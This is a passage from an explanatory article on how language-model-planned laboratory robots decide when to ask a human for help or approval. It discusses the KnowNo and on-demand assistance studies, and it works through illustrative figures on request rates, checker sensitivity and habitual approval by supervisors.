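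That is still a lot of questions for a 75 percent success rate. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and the language model dates from 2023, so a laboratory with clear plans and a newer model should need fewer. The guarantee also holds only if the new situations resemble the calibration cases, the text describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person answers faithfully.

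KnowNo also tests only whether the model is unsure what to do, while the technician needs to know whether the robot has permission. If R1 is missing and R2 is the only rack in sight, the model may give "pick up R2" a score of 0.95. That leaves one option, so the robot takes the wrong samples without asking. A laboratory could use such a method to detect an ambiguous instruction, but it would still have to compare the chosen step with the approval record.

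### Asking for help after a failure

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which two robots collect rubbish from several rooms. When an action fails, the language model decides whether to try again or call an operator. If it calls, planning stops and the operator fixes the problem by remote control. The operator then reports in ordinary words what they did, and the model writes a new plan from there.

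The robot needs the report because a person's help can make the old plan wrong. If the operator has already put a towel in the transport robot's box, a plan that begins by searching for the towel will fail. The technician's robot would also need a report if someone moved R1 by hand during a safe hold.

Twelve people tried the system with six pieces of rubbish and a limit of 25 minutes. On average, they cleared 2.7 pieces when they controlled the robots throughout and 1.6 when they helped on request. Without help, the robots cleared none, typically because they kept searching for an object they had dropped or couldn't detect. The difference between constant control and help on request wasn't statistically significant, but 12 people may be too few to detect a real difference.

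The workload results are less encouraging. Some participants said that helping on request was less tiring, but questionnaire scores showed no clear difference. Everyone did the tests in the same order, starting with full control, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Hasegawa and colleagues also say they can't separate the benefit of the operator's physical help from that of the report.

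Some participants answered a request by typing instructions when the robot needed them to take the controls, and the attempt failed. A request should therefore specify what kind of response the robot needs. "The robot can't pick up R1 and needs you to move it" calls for a different response from "The robot can pick up R2 and needs your permission", even though both requests follow a missing or failed grasp.

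An operator's report isn't an approval either. An operator who says "I have put R1 on the trolley" is telling the model where R1 is, but hasn't given the robot permission to push the trolley.

### How many requests one person can answer

The cost of asking depends on how many harmless changes the software mistakes for material ones. As an illustration, suppose a robot replans 20 times an hour and 2 of the new plans contain a material change. A checker catches both but also flags a quarter of the other 18:

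requests per hour = 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 6.5

share that are warranted = 2 ÷ 6.5 = 31 percent

The technician gets a request about every nine minutes, and more than two-thirds of them are unnecessary. If the robot stopped for each request as long as the surgical robot STAR did for a plan when operating on a live pig, it would lose about 18 minutes in every hour. One person supervising three such robots would get 19.5 requests an hour.

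Two changes would help, again with invented figures:

| | Requests per hour | Warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.5 | 31% |
| Half as many replans, 2 of them still material | 4 | 50% |
| Checker flags only 5 percent of harmless changes | 2.9 | 69% |

Repeated requests take time, and people may also start approving them without reading them closely. Approving is the right answer to all the unnecessary requests and probably to some of the warranted ones, because a technician may well accept a material change after looking at it. Someone who has pressed "yes" 30 times without regretting it has little reason to read the next request closely. None of the studies above tests this effect. Ren and colleagues assume that people answer faithfully, and each of Shaikh and Goodrich's participants judged only nine stops.

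Habitual acceptance can make a more sensitive checker the worse choice. If the technician reads half of the requests when there are 6.5 an hour and approves the rest unread, only one of the two material changes gets a real decision on average. A less sensitive checker that catches 90 percent of material changes and flags 5 percent of harmless ones makes 2.7 requests an hour. If the technician reads nine in ten of those, 1.62 material changes get a real decision (0.9 × 1.8), even though the checker itself misses more. Whether this happens depends on how people's attention falls as requests increase, so the laboratory has to measure it.

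It could do that by occasionally sending a test request that the technician ought to refuse, such as a plan that carries R2. The robot would stay in its hold and wouldn't act on the plan even if the technician approved it. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If the technician approves several of the tests, adding more requests won't improve the robot's supervision.

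A limit on how often the robot asks for approval may delay a question, but it must never let a material change go ahead unapproved. Shaikh and Goodrich planned such a limit to avoid irritating people, with no two event-based questions in a row without a timed one in between. If the door is blocked and the padded gripper fails a minute later, the robot should stay stopped and put both changes in one request, which also lets the technician judge them together.
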